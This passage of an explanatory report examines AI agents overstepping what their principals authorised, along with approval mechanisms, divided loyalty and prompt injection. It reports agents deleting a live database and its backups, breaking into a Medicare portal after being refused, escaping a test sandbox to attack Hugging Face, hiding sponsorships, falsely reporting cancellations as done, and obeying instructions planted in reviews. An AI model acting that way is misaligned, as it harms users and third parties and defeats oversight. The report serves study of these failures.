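Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain this by comparing two kinds of cost. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a certain tool, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool, and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. The expected cost of leaving the tool out is θc⁻, and the expected cost of calling it is (1 − θ)c⁺. The agent does better to call it when

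θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the agent should call any tool that has more than a 20% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, more tools pass this threshold. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers do not claim that language models make this calculation.

The standard is deliberately strict, allowing only the calls that the words of the request require. People judged 340 of the extra calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The share of wanted calls was somewhat higher after vague requests, at 15.6%. A traveller who asks for her money back may be happy for the agent to look for earlier offers from the airline, but less happy for it to read her bank statements.

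Asking the models to justify each planned call against the user's words did not help, and on the less precise requests it raised the average ratio from 2.28 to 2.42. This may help explain why more reasoning did not reduce overreach in AuthorizationBench, since a model can use the extra reasoning to justify going ahead. Telling the models to remove the unjustified calls before acting lowered the ratio to 1.74, but they also dropped a few calls they needed. An exact list of permitted tools worked best, with an average ratio of 0.96, but someone would have to know in advance which tools the task needs. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion.

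### Three incidents of 2026

According to Ji and colleagues, a programming agent working on PocketOS's staging system, a separate copy for trying out changes, deleted the company's live database and its backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that rely on PocketOS's software. Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that did not confine the agent to the staging system. Qu and colleagues describe the job as a migration and cite a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to the post's title, the deletion took nine seconds. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither quotes the instruction, so it is hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood a limit or never received one.

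OpenAI was both the provider and the principal in a case from 19 June, Australian time. One of its internal agents was researching public spending on medicines as part of a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent failed to obtain non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Australian ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal had earlier denied the agent access to certain information. Such a refusal gives an agent good reason to conclude that it lacks permission.

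OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company notified the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tips. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

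The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's research task still created a lot of work for people who had no part in it. The agency's security staff spent days confirming the weakness and investigating the breach, and the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation.

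The third incident, in July, involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had given many internal agents a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them away from outside systems. They got out and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that their main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

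Such incidents do not show how often agents overreach, because the reports leave out how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The incidents that become public are also unusual. A deleted production database makes the news, but even the owner may not notice a few deleted promotions like Emily's. Some incidents may also go unreported because companies do not check for them. The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI reviewed its own records. The company also found more than 50 instances of its agents posting images from ChatGPT users to photo-sharing sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

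It is unclear how to count cases of overreach, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one case or about 700. Both OpenAI incidents involved internal agents, and the one that entered the Medicare portal lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, so a customer's agent might behave differently.

### Persistence and restraint

An agent must persist through obstacles to be useful, but a persistent agent may also try to get around a refusal. This conflict contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite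 meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it carried on without asking and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Engadget reports that OpenAI intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to reward the correct behaviour in training. If the rewards favour restraint too strongly, those versions may again stop before the job is done.

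GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, also went beyond its limits in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it before release in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In 29.2% of runs, it completed attacks that nobody had authorised, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

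Misunderstanding cannot explain all of these results, because in some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. Its reasoning was that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, but neither reason would by itself give a human agent the authority to act.

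## Permissions, approval requests and their limits

The traveller would still have her return flight if the agent had been unable to cancel it, or if it had needed her approval first. A principal can limit an agent in five main ways. The table applies each to the refund.

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access (only emails from the airline) | Reading her bank statements | A false or rude message to the airline |
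| Spending limit (€50 per payment) | Buying a €300 replacement ticket | Several small fees she did not want |
| Written rule ("cash only") | Accepting a voucher | Anything the rule leaves out, such as cancelling the return flight |
| Approval before a cancellation | A cancellation she reads about and refuses | A cancellation she approves without reading |
| Reversible actions only (drafts, a recycle bin) | Permanent loss of an email | A mistake she notices too late to undo |

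### Limits set in advance

Narrow access is the most dependable limit because it does not rely on the model's judgement. An agent without the airline password cannot cancel anything, but it also cannot log in to file the claim. Programmers often use a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

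Permission and approval controls usually check one action at a time, and a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then sends to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's rule.

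A spending limit restricts how much an agent can spend but not what it can buy. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an agent proposed two purchases nobody had requested, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. A limit of $50 per purchase would have allowed both, and a limit low enough to stop them might also have blocked the airport ride the user needed.

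A written rule is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. If the rule is just a sentence in the prompt, the model may not follow it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A separate program that checks each action before it runs can enforce a rule more firmly, but the program has to recognise which actions the rule covers. Yan built one that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation of rules that banned one kind of action, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included many ambiguous tools.

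Reversible actions give the principal time to correct a mistake. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, or a chance to undo it afterwards. Undoing an action does little once someone has read the email or the agent has seen the private data. Recovery also requires that the agent cannot destroy the means of recovery. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

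### DelegationBench and the decision to ask

An agent that recognised important decisions could act alone on the rest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models can recognise them. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some background and one proposed action. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. If an instruction could refer to either of two files called final_report.pdf, the agent needs to ask which one the user means. Before permanently deleting a file, it may need permission even when it knows which file the user means.

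Of the scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. In the first scenario, the agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In the second, it proposes deleting the image permanently. Ten models answered every scenario five times, giving 7,800 answers.

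Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. All three agreed on 79, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three differed on the other 7. They agreed more about whether the agent should act than about why it should hold back. Claude Sonnet 5's score varied by about 25 percentage points depending on which student's labels Pochampally scored it against, although the ranking of the models stayed similar. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the models compare than of how often any of them is right.

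DelegationBench found three gaps between what such scores suggest and what models do. One is that a model can agree with people without responding to the features that matter. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that matched the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher share than eight of the ten models achieved. But the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' answers changed in the expected direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of them. The rule had an unfair advantage because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed most with the students, showed a similar weakness: its willingness to act did not change in any of the 12 pairs that raised the stakes.

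A changed answer is not always better, and the students' votes shifted as expected in only 20 pairs. The students were also more lenient than the models about actions the user had not requested. When a user asked only for a review of calendar conflicts and the agent proposed moving a meeting, no model would still act, but most students would still have let the agent move it. Of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, 13 were flawed because they also changed something else.

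Test results also depend on the format of the question. Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, such as a menu of options or an open question. How often a model chose to act varied between formats by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the most consistent model, and by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, the least consistent.

The last gap is between judging an action and carrying out a task. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, without showing the models a proposed action. All ten models stopped to ask less often than when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 32.5% to 20.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 19.2% to 15.8%. The cause is unclear, because the task version also used a different response format and never mentioned permission. But the drop may help explain why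 agents overreach in tests such as AuthorizationBench, even though models nearly always hold back from unrequested actions when asked for a judgement.

The gaps appeared where the instructions were ambiguous. When a written rule settled the answer, the three models Pochampally tested were right in 97.3% to 100% of cases, and their only mistake was to ask unnecessary questions. These cases were mostly artificial, and real rules are rarely so complete.

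The principal's reply can also fail to settle the agent's question. Pochampally gave the same reply, "yes, go ahead", to 227 of the agents' questions. The agents then acted after 97.5% of the simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing.

### Rules that users write themselves

People who could decide in advance whether to allow an action often choose to postpone the decision. In August 2026, Yan had 113 US residents who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and 7 that overreached, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing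 information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

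The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The time they saved compared with approving every action could also be due to chance.

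The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. No task required private information, so choosing "never" for it would not have interfered with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

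People who set their own rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. This difference is harder to explain. The people with their own rules saw only the kinds of action they had marked "ask". Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

An approved action may not be overreach if the principal wants it. In the group with their own rules, all 31 people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight agreed to it, and some of them may have thought it a good idea. The money and the private messages were also imaginary, so participants had little reason to be strict. Still, some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted the agent to handle various actions, including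 some that later turned up as overreach. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" about such an action later received a request for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

The model that reviewed actions sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three necessary ones, and the participants allowed almost half of the overreach. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach in this experiment, but also the three necessary actions.

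### Approving without reading

The best usage data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to request permission for most commands and file changes by default. One Anthropic post reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later one, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported 97%. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions for commands, many so broad that they allow almost anything.

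People who approve many requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Most requests are for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that this has happened. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one request per session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

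Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed the danger even when they had answered few requests. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when it replaced the requests with an automatic check for many customers, and reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach, a version of the check missed 17%.

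Users also sometimes make bad approvals because the request doesn't contain enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak review by the user had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

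Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps people reject unsafe requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. When the request only briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe ones. They approved 32.5% when they could also see the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. A version that joined the relevant steps into one statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, lowered this to 24.2%, although the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. Volunteers with the extra information took a median of 33 to 39 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those with the brief description.

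People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. A plan covers the whole task, so it may be easier to compare with what the user wanted, though some users probably reject a plan just because they want a different approach. Usage research by Anthropic, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

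For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. This matters for systems that learn from past approvals. The researchers also recommend that a request show whether the action can be undone, and that users be able to reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach.

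### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the probability that the principal does not want the action, L her loss if it goes ahead, d the probability that she refuses it when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose the traveller values her time at €36 an hour, or one cent per second. Losing the return flight would cost her €300, and 1 in 100 of the agent's proposals to cancel a booking is a mistake. One in 100 reminders to the airline is unnecessary, and sending it would cost her €5 in goodwill. The table combines these invented numbers with the response times and refusal rates that Hossain and colleagues measured. The third row uses the 5% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers instead.

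| Question to the traveller | Expected loss without asking | Loss prevented by asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the flight? (ordinary request) | €3.00 | €1.35 | €0.16 |
| Cancel the flight? (request with fuller evidence) | €3.00 | €2.27 | €0.33 |
| Cancel the flight? (ordinary request, after 50 others) | €3.00 | €0.15 | €0.16 |
| Send a reminder? (ordinary request) | €0.05 | €0.02 | €0.16 |

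The fuller request about the flight is the most worthwhile, even though it takes twice as long to read. Asking about reminders wastes her time. If the agent asks about 50 of them first, it uses about €8 of her time to prevent about €1 of loss, and by then she may be too inattentive for even the flight request to be worth making.

The calculation leaves out some disadvantages of asking. The volunteers also refused 8% of harmless requests with the ordinary version and 14% with the most informative one. If the agent asks while the traveller is asleep, the claim may wait until morning. But L includes only the traveller's own losses, so a principal who follows this rule will have the agent ask too rarely about actions that mainly hurt third parties.

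Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied reviewer fatigue in a simulation with 125 actions by programming agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until the number of reviews reached a set capacity. Each review after that lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked for approval of every action. The best policy asked about 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

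In Turan's model, asking for approval less often can be safer because reviewers are assumed to tire. Turan presents this as a result about the model, not about people. Anthropic's testers also became less careful over time, but their refusal rate started at about 17%, far below that of the perfect reviewer in the simulation. Real reviewers might therefore benefit less from getting fewer requests.

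A system that asks for approval less often has to pick the right actions to ask about. When a language model scored the actions in Turan's deliberately difficult examples for risk, it could catch every dangerous action only by also stopping nearly all the safe ones. The principal can make part of this choice herself by setting a fixed list of actions that always need her approval, such as payments, cancellations and permanent deletions. The traveller's list would have brought the cancelled flight to her attention, but the agent could still have accepted the voucher without asking her.

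## Other parties who steer the agent

Even if the traveller's agent asks her before accepting anything, someone else may have influenced which offers it shows her. Suppose it recommends a claims company that will keep €60 of her €240. She approves because she does not know that the company pays the agent's provider for each customer.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes control over a software agent as layered, because several companies have shaped the agent before the user types a request. The agent also reads text from websites and strangers, and it cannot reliably tell whose text to obey. The table gives one way each influence could affect the refund.

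| Source | How the influence enters | What the traveller sees | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Examples and rewards in training | The agent's usual behaviour | It refuses to write a threat |
| Company that offers the agent | Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Usually nothing | It recommends the claims company |
| Airline's website | Order of options, preselected choices, forms | Nothing, unless she opens the page | It picks the voucher |
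| Tool or sub-agent | The results it returns | The main agent's summary | A paid listing looks like an ordinary result |
| Stranger | Text in a review, email or web page | Nothing, unless she reads the same text | It sends out her passport number |

Riedl and Desai cite the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, under which, when instructions conflict, a model obeys the platform first, then the developer, then the user. This order lets a provider set safety rules that users cannot override, but the provider could also use its priority to favour a business partner.

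An agent may hand part of a job to a second agent, called a sub-agent, which may come from another provider and have its own system prompt. Human agents use sub-agents too, and Cheong and colleagues note that the law treats each link in such a chain as a separate principal-agent relationship. The traveller may never learn that her agent used a sub-agent. If the sub-agent favours a partner, the main agent may pass on the result as neutral. Tools can bring in advertising in a similar way, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tool servers that serve advertisements to agents. The experiments below do not isolate the effect of sub-agents, so it is unclear how often sub-agents pass on a bias.

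### What loyalty adds to helpfulness

A human agent who secretly took a commission from the claims company would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai find no equivalent duty in computer science, where developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys it for $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful and has done no apparent harm, since the user got the item within budget, but she has lost $25 and may never know that the cheaper offer existed.

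The agent might also choose the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the model picked up in training. Riedl and Desai consider this disloyal too, even though nobody paid for the preference.

A provider can limit what an agent does without being disloyal. No principal can authorise an unlawful act, and a human agent who refuses an instruction has to tell the principal. If the traveller's agent refuses to forge a receipt and tells her so, she can object or use another service. She can't do either in response to a preference she doesn't know about.

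Following the same instruction can be acceptable or disloyal, depending on whom the agent represents. In one example from OpenAI's rules, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe its own company's instead. Riedl and Desai do not object to this when the assistant represents the seller, but they would object if a shopping agent working for the buyer did the same.

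### Models told to favour a sponsor

Researchers can test for divided loyalty by giving a model a sponsor and a customer whose interests conflict. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend one of two flights for a booking company. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

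On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and modelled the probability P of a sponsored recommendation as

P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ).

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's cost and the company's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other costs $600, the expression next to β is −0.7 for a user with $1,000 and −0.0035 for one with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's cost, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.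 An instruction to favour the sponsor was apparently enough to make models do so, whatever the sponsor paid, although models that already favoured it strongly had little room to respond to a higher commission.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but the models often brought up a sponsored flight. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and left out the price in 21%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a user who checked the facts would not have discovered the bias.

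Instructions to put the customer first made many models favor the customer more, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. A more specific request worked better. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

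But someone who delegates a whole purchase may not think to ask for a comparison table, and a table does not help when every option is bad. In another experiment, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

People who make the final choice themselves may still be influenced in this way. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. The last column of the table takes the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and averages it across people, counting anyone who noticed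 no bias as zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

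The warning and labels made people better at spotting the promoted books, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Disclosure may therefore do little to protect a user whose agent openly recommends a partner. The stakes were low, and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. After learning about the sponsorship, most people who had chosen to keep their book rather than take a dollar still kept it.

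In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the sponsor's instructions. The results show how models respond to such instructions, but not how often providers give them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and extended them to 31 European markets in August. However, an advertisement next to an answer does not show that the advertiser influenced the answer.

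### Shops that steer the agent

An online shop can influence an agent without access to the agent's instructions. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one product that was best for the user. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, countdowns and extra charges that appear late. The products and final prices were the same in both. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version with sales techniques.

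Even the strongest of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the 20 general shopping tasks, sponsored placement alone cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. With more reasoning and all eight techniques in use, it bought the best product in 90.0% of runs on these tasks. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products on 88 pages, the model with high reasoning fell from 90.0% in the neutral version to zero. In all 50 failed runs, it bought an acceptable product from the first page without looking at the second.

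Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Seeing the product more often does not fully explain the increase in purchases.

In *SovereignPA-Bench*, by contrast, Liu (2026) found that sponsored labels had little effect. Across 17 open-weight models choosing among six options per booking, moving a more expensive option to the top with a "Sponsored" label raised the share of runs that booked it only from 11% to 12%. This may be because the agents had a clear rule, to take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, and could see all six prices at once. A shop probably has more influence when the agent has to search a long catalogue and weigh several preferences.

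Forms had a much larger effect in Liu's tests, where the user had told the agent to share only what the service needed. When Liu added two "recommended" fields that the service did not need, the share of runs in which the agent sent unnecessary personal details rose from 2.4% to 58%. In 24%, these details included something sensitive, such as a health condition or passport number.

Liu also had agents cancel subscriptions on sites that offered discounts or a pause instead. No model accepted such an offer when the user had ruled them out beforehand. Without that instruction, four models accepted a discount or pause in some or all of their runs. Agents failed to cancel in 440 of the runs with obstacles, and in 184 of those they told the user that they had succeeded, so the user would have kept paying without knowing it.

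Better procedures can help. Li and colleagues made agents write down the user's aims before browsing and check the decision before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue from zero to 80.0%. With the same procedure, a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4.2% on the easier tasks, and 22.9% after extra training. More reasoning alone may be less reliable. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models and found that reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked but did not remove the bias.

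### Hidden instructions and leading questions

A stranger can also steer an agent by putting instructions in text it will read, such as a product review or an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model processes the user's request and the stranger's text together, and is trained to follow instructions. The user may notice nothing unusual, because the agent can carry out both her task and the stranger's.

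In some of Liu's bookings, a review included a request addressed to AI assistants. When the request was for two of the user's personal details, at least one of them reached the seller in 41% of runs, compared with 0.7% without the review. When the request was to book a particular option, bookings of that option rose from 12% to 33%. These rates may not apply to the strongest agents, since Liu tested only open-weight models and mostly switched off their extended reasoning.

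A stranger can sometimes steer an agent just by asking. Cheong and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents disclosed 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone other than their owner made a request and called it urgent. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request but complied without doing so.

The airline might ask the traveller's agent for the lowest offer she would accept. An honest and helpful answer would weaken her position. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have neglected this conflict because they usually train and test agents with only the user present. Agents now also talk to other people on the user's behalf, such as when they phone a restaurant to book a table.

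Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, measured how much private information an agent gives away in such exchanges. A second model plays the other party and tries to work out the principal's secrets from the agent's reply. The leakage L is

L = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the other party can recover it, from 0 to 1. If the agent reveals the traveller's lowest acceptable offer (importance 3) but not her travel plans (importance 1), L is 3/4. The researchers then trained models with a reward of U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the task from 0 to 1. An agent that says nothing useful therefore gains nothing by keeping secrets.

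This training lowered leakage in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points for the two larger models, which are still small by current standards. Stronger models leak information too. GPT-5.5, for example, revealed a tenant's budget while negotiating a rental. The other party in training was a fixed model, so a person who keeps asking in new ways might still extract more.

### Proposals for loyal agents

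Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user except where loyalty would break the law. They hope that companies will adopt this as good practice, partly because courts may treat those that do more favorably. Desai and Riedl expect that companies offering agents will have to show that they have no conflicts of interest.

Other proposals place the duty on the company, since software cannot owe one. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would give developers duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour towards users. Developers could still make money, but not through design choices that mainly put their revenue ahead of users' welfare. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would require a provider to disclose a conflict of interest, remove it or refuse the service. Cheong and colleagues point to laws for human agents, such as a California law that bars talent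 agents from sharing fees with the employers who hire their clients. A similar rule could ban the claims company's payment to the traveller's provider.

A user could also have an independent agent that earns nothing from sellers, but someone would have to pay for it. Salvi and colleagues note that language models are expensive to run and that their use is growing faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive. Without advertising, providers would probably have to charge users more, and few households pay for AI now. Only better-off users might then be able to afford a loyal agent. A subscription also creates a conflict of interest, because a provider that charges a fixed fee saves money by doing less work on each request.

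Loyalty is also hard to verify from outside. The clearest test is to run the same request with and without the suspected influence, as Li and colleagues did, but an outsider can't switch off a provider's secret instructions. Auditors often reach models through an API, which may give different recommendations from the consumer app, and the same question can lead to different recommendations each time. Measurement errors can hide a bias too. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of replies, though the original results had led them to expect about 65%. The figure was low because the model judging the replies had used up its word limit before reaching a verdict.

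Asking the agent to explain its choice does not solve this, because a model's stated reasons may omit what influenced it. Cheong and colleagues therefore call for records that show which company shaped which behaviour. Providers hold most of the relevant evidence, so a law might also presume they are at fault unless they show otherwise.

An agent that was completely loyal to its user would endanger everyone else. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent which ignored its provider's safety rules to serve its user could become a willing accomplice. Riedl and Desai propose an exception for unlawful acts, which would rule out the worst cases, but an agent can also harm others lawfully, for instance by wearing down a small business until it settles a weak claim. Huang and colleagues set a narrower aim for their agents, which may withhold a principal's secrets but should remain truthful.

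A provider may also owe loyalty to people on opposite sides. Under agency law, someone who represents several principals needs the informed consent of all of them. If the traveller and the airline both used agents from the same company, each would have to know this before consenting.

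## How others can tell who an agent is and for whom it acts

Suppose someone logs in to the traveller's airline account and asks the airline to send the €240 to a new bank account. The airline may be unable to tell whether this is the traveller, her agent or a thief, because all three would use the same password.

The airline has to find out whether it is dealing with software, which agent it is, who the agent's principal is, and what the agent may do. The table shows what could go wrong with the refund if any one of these stays unknown.

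| Question | What could go wrong without an answer |
|---|---|
| Is this software? | The airline's security system mistakes the rapid clicking for an attack and locks the traveller's account. |
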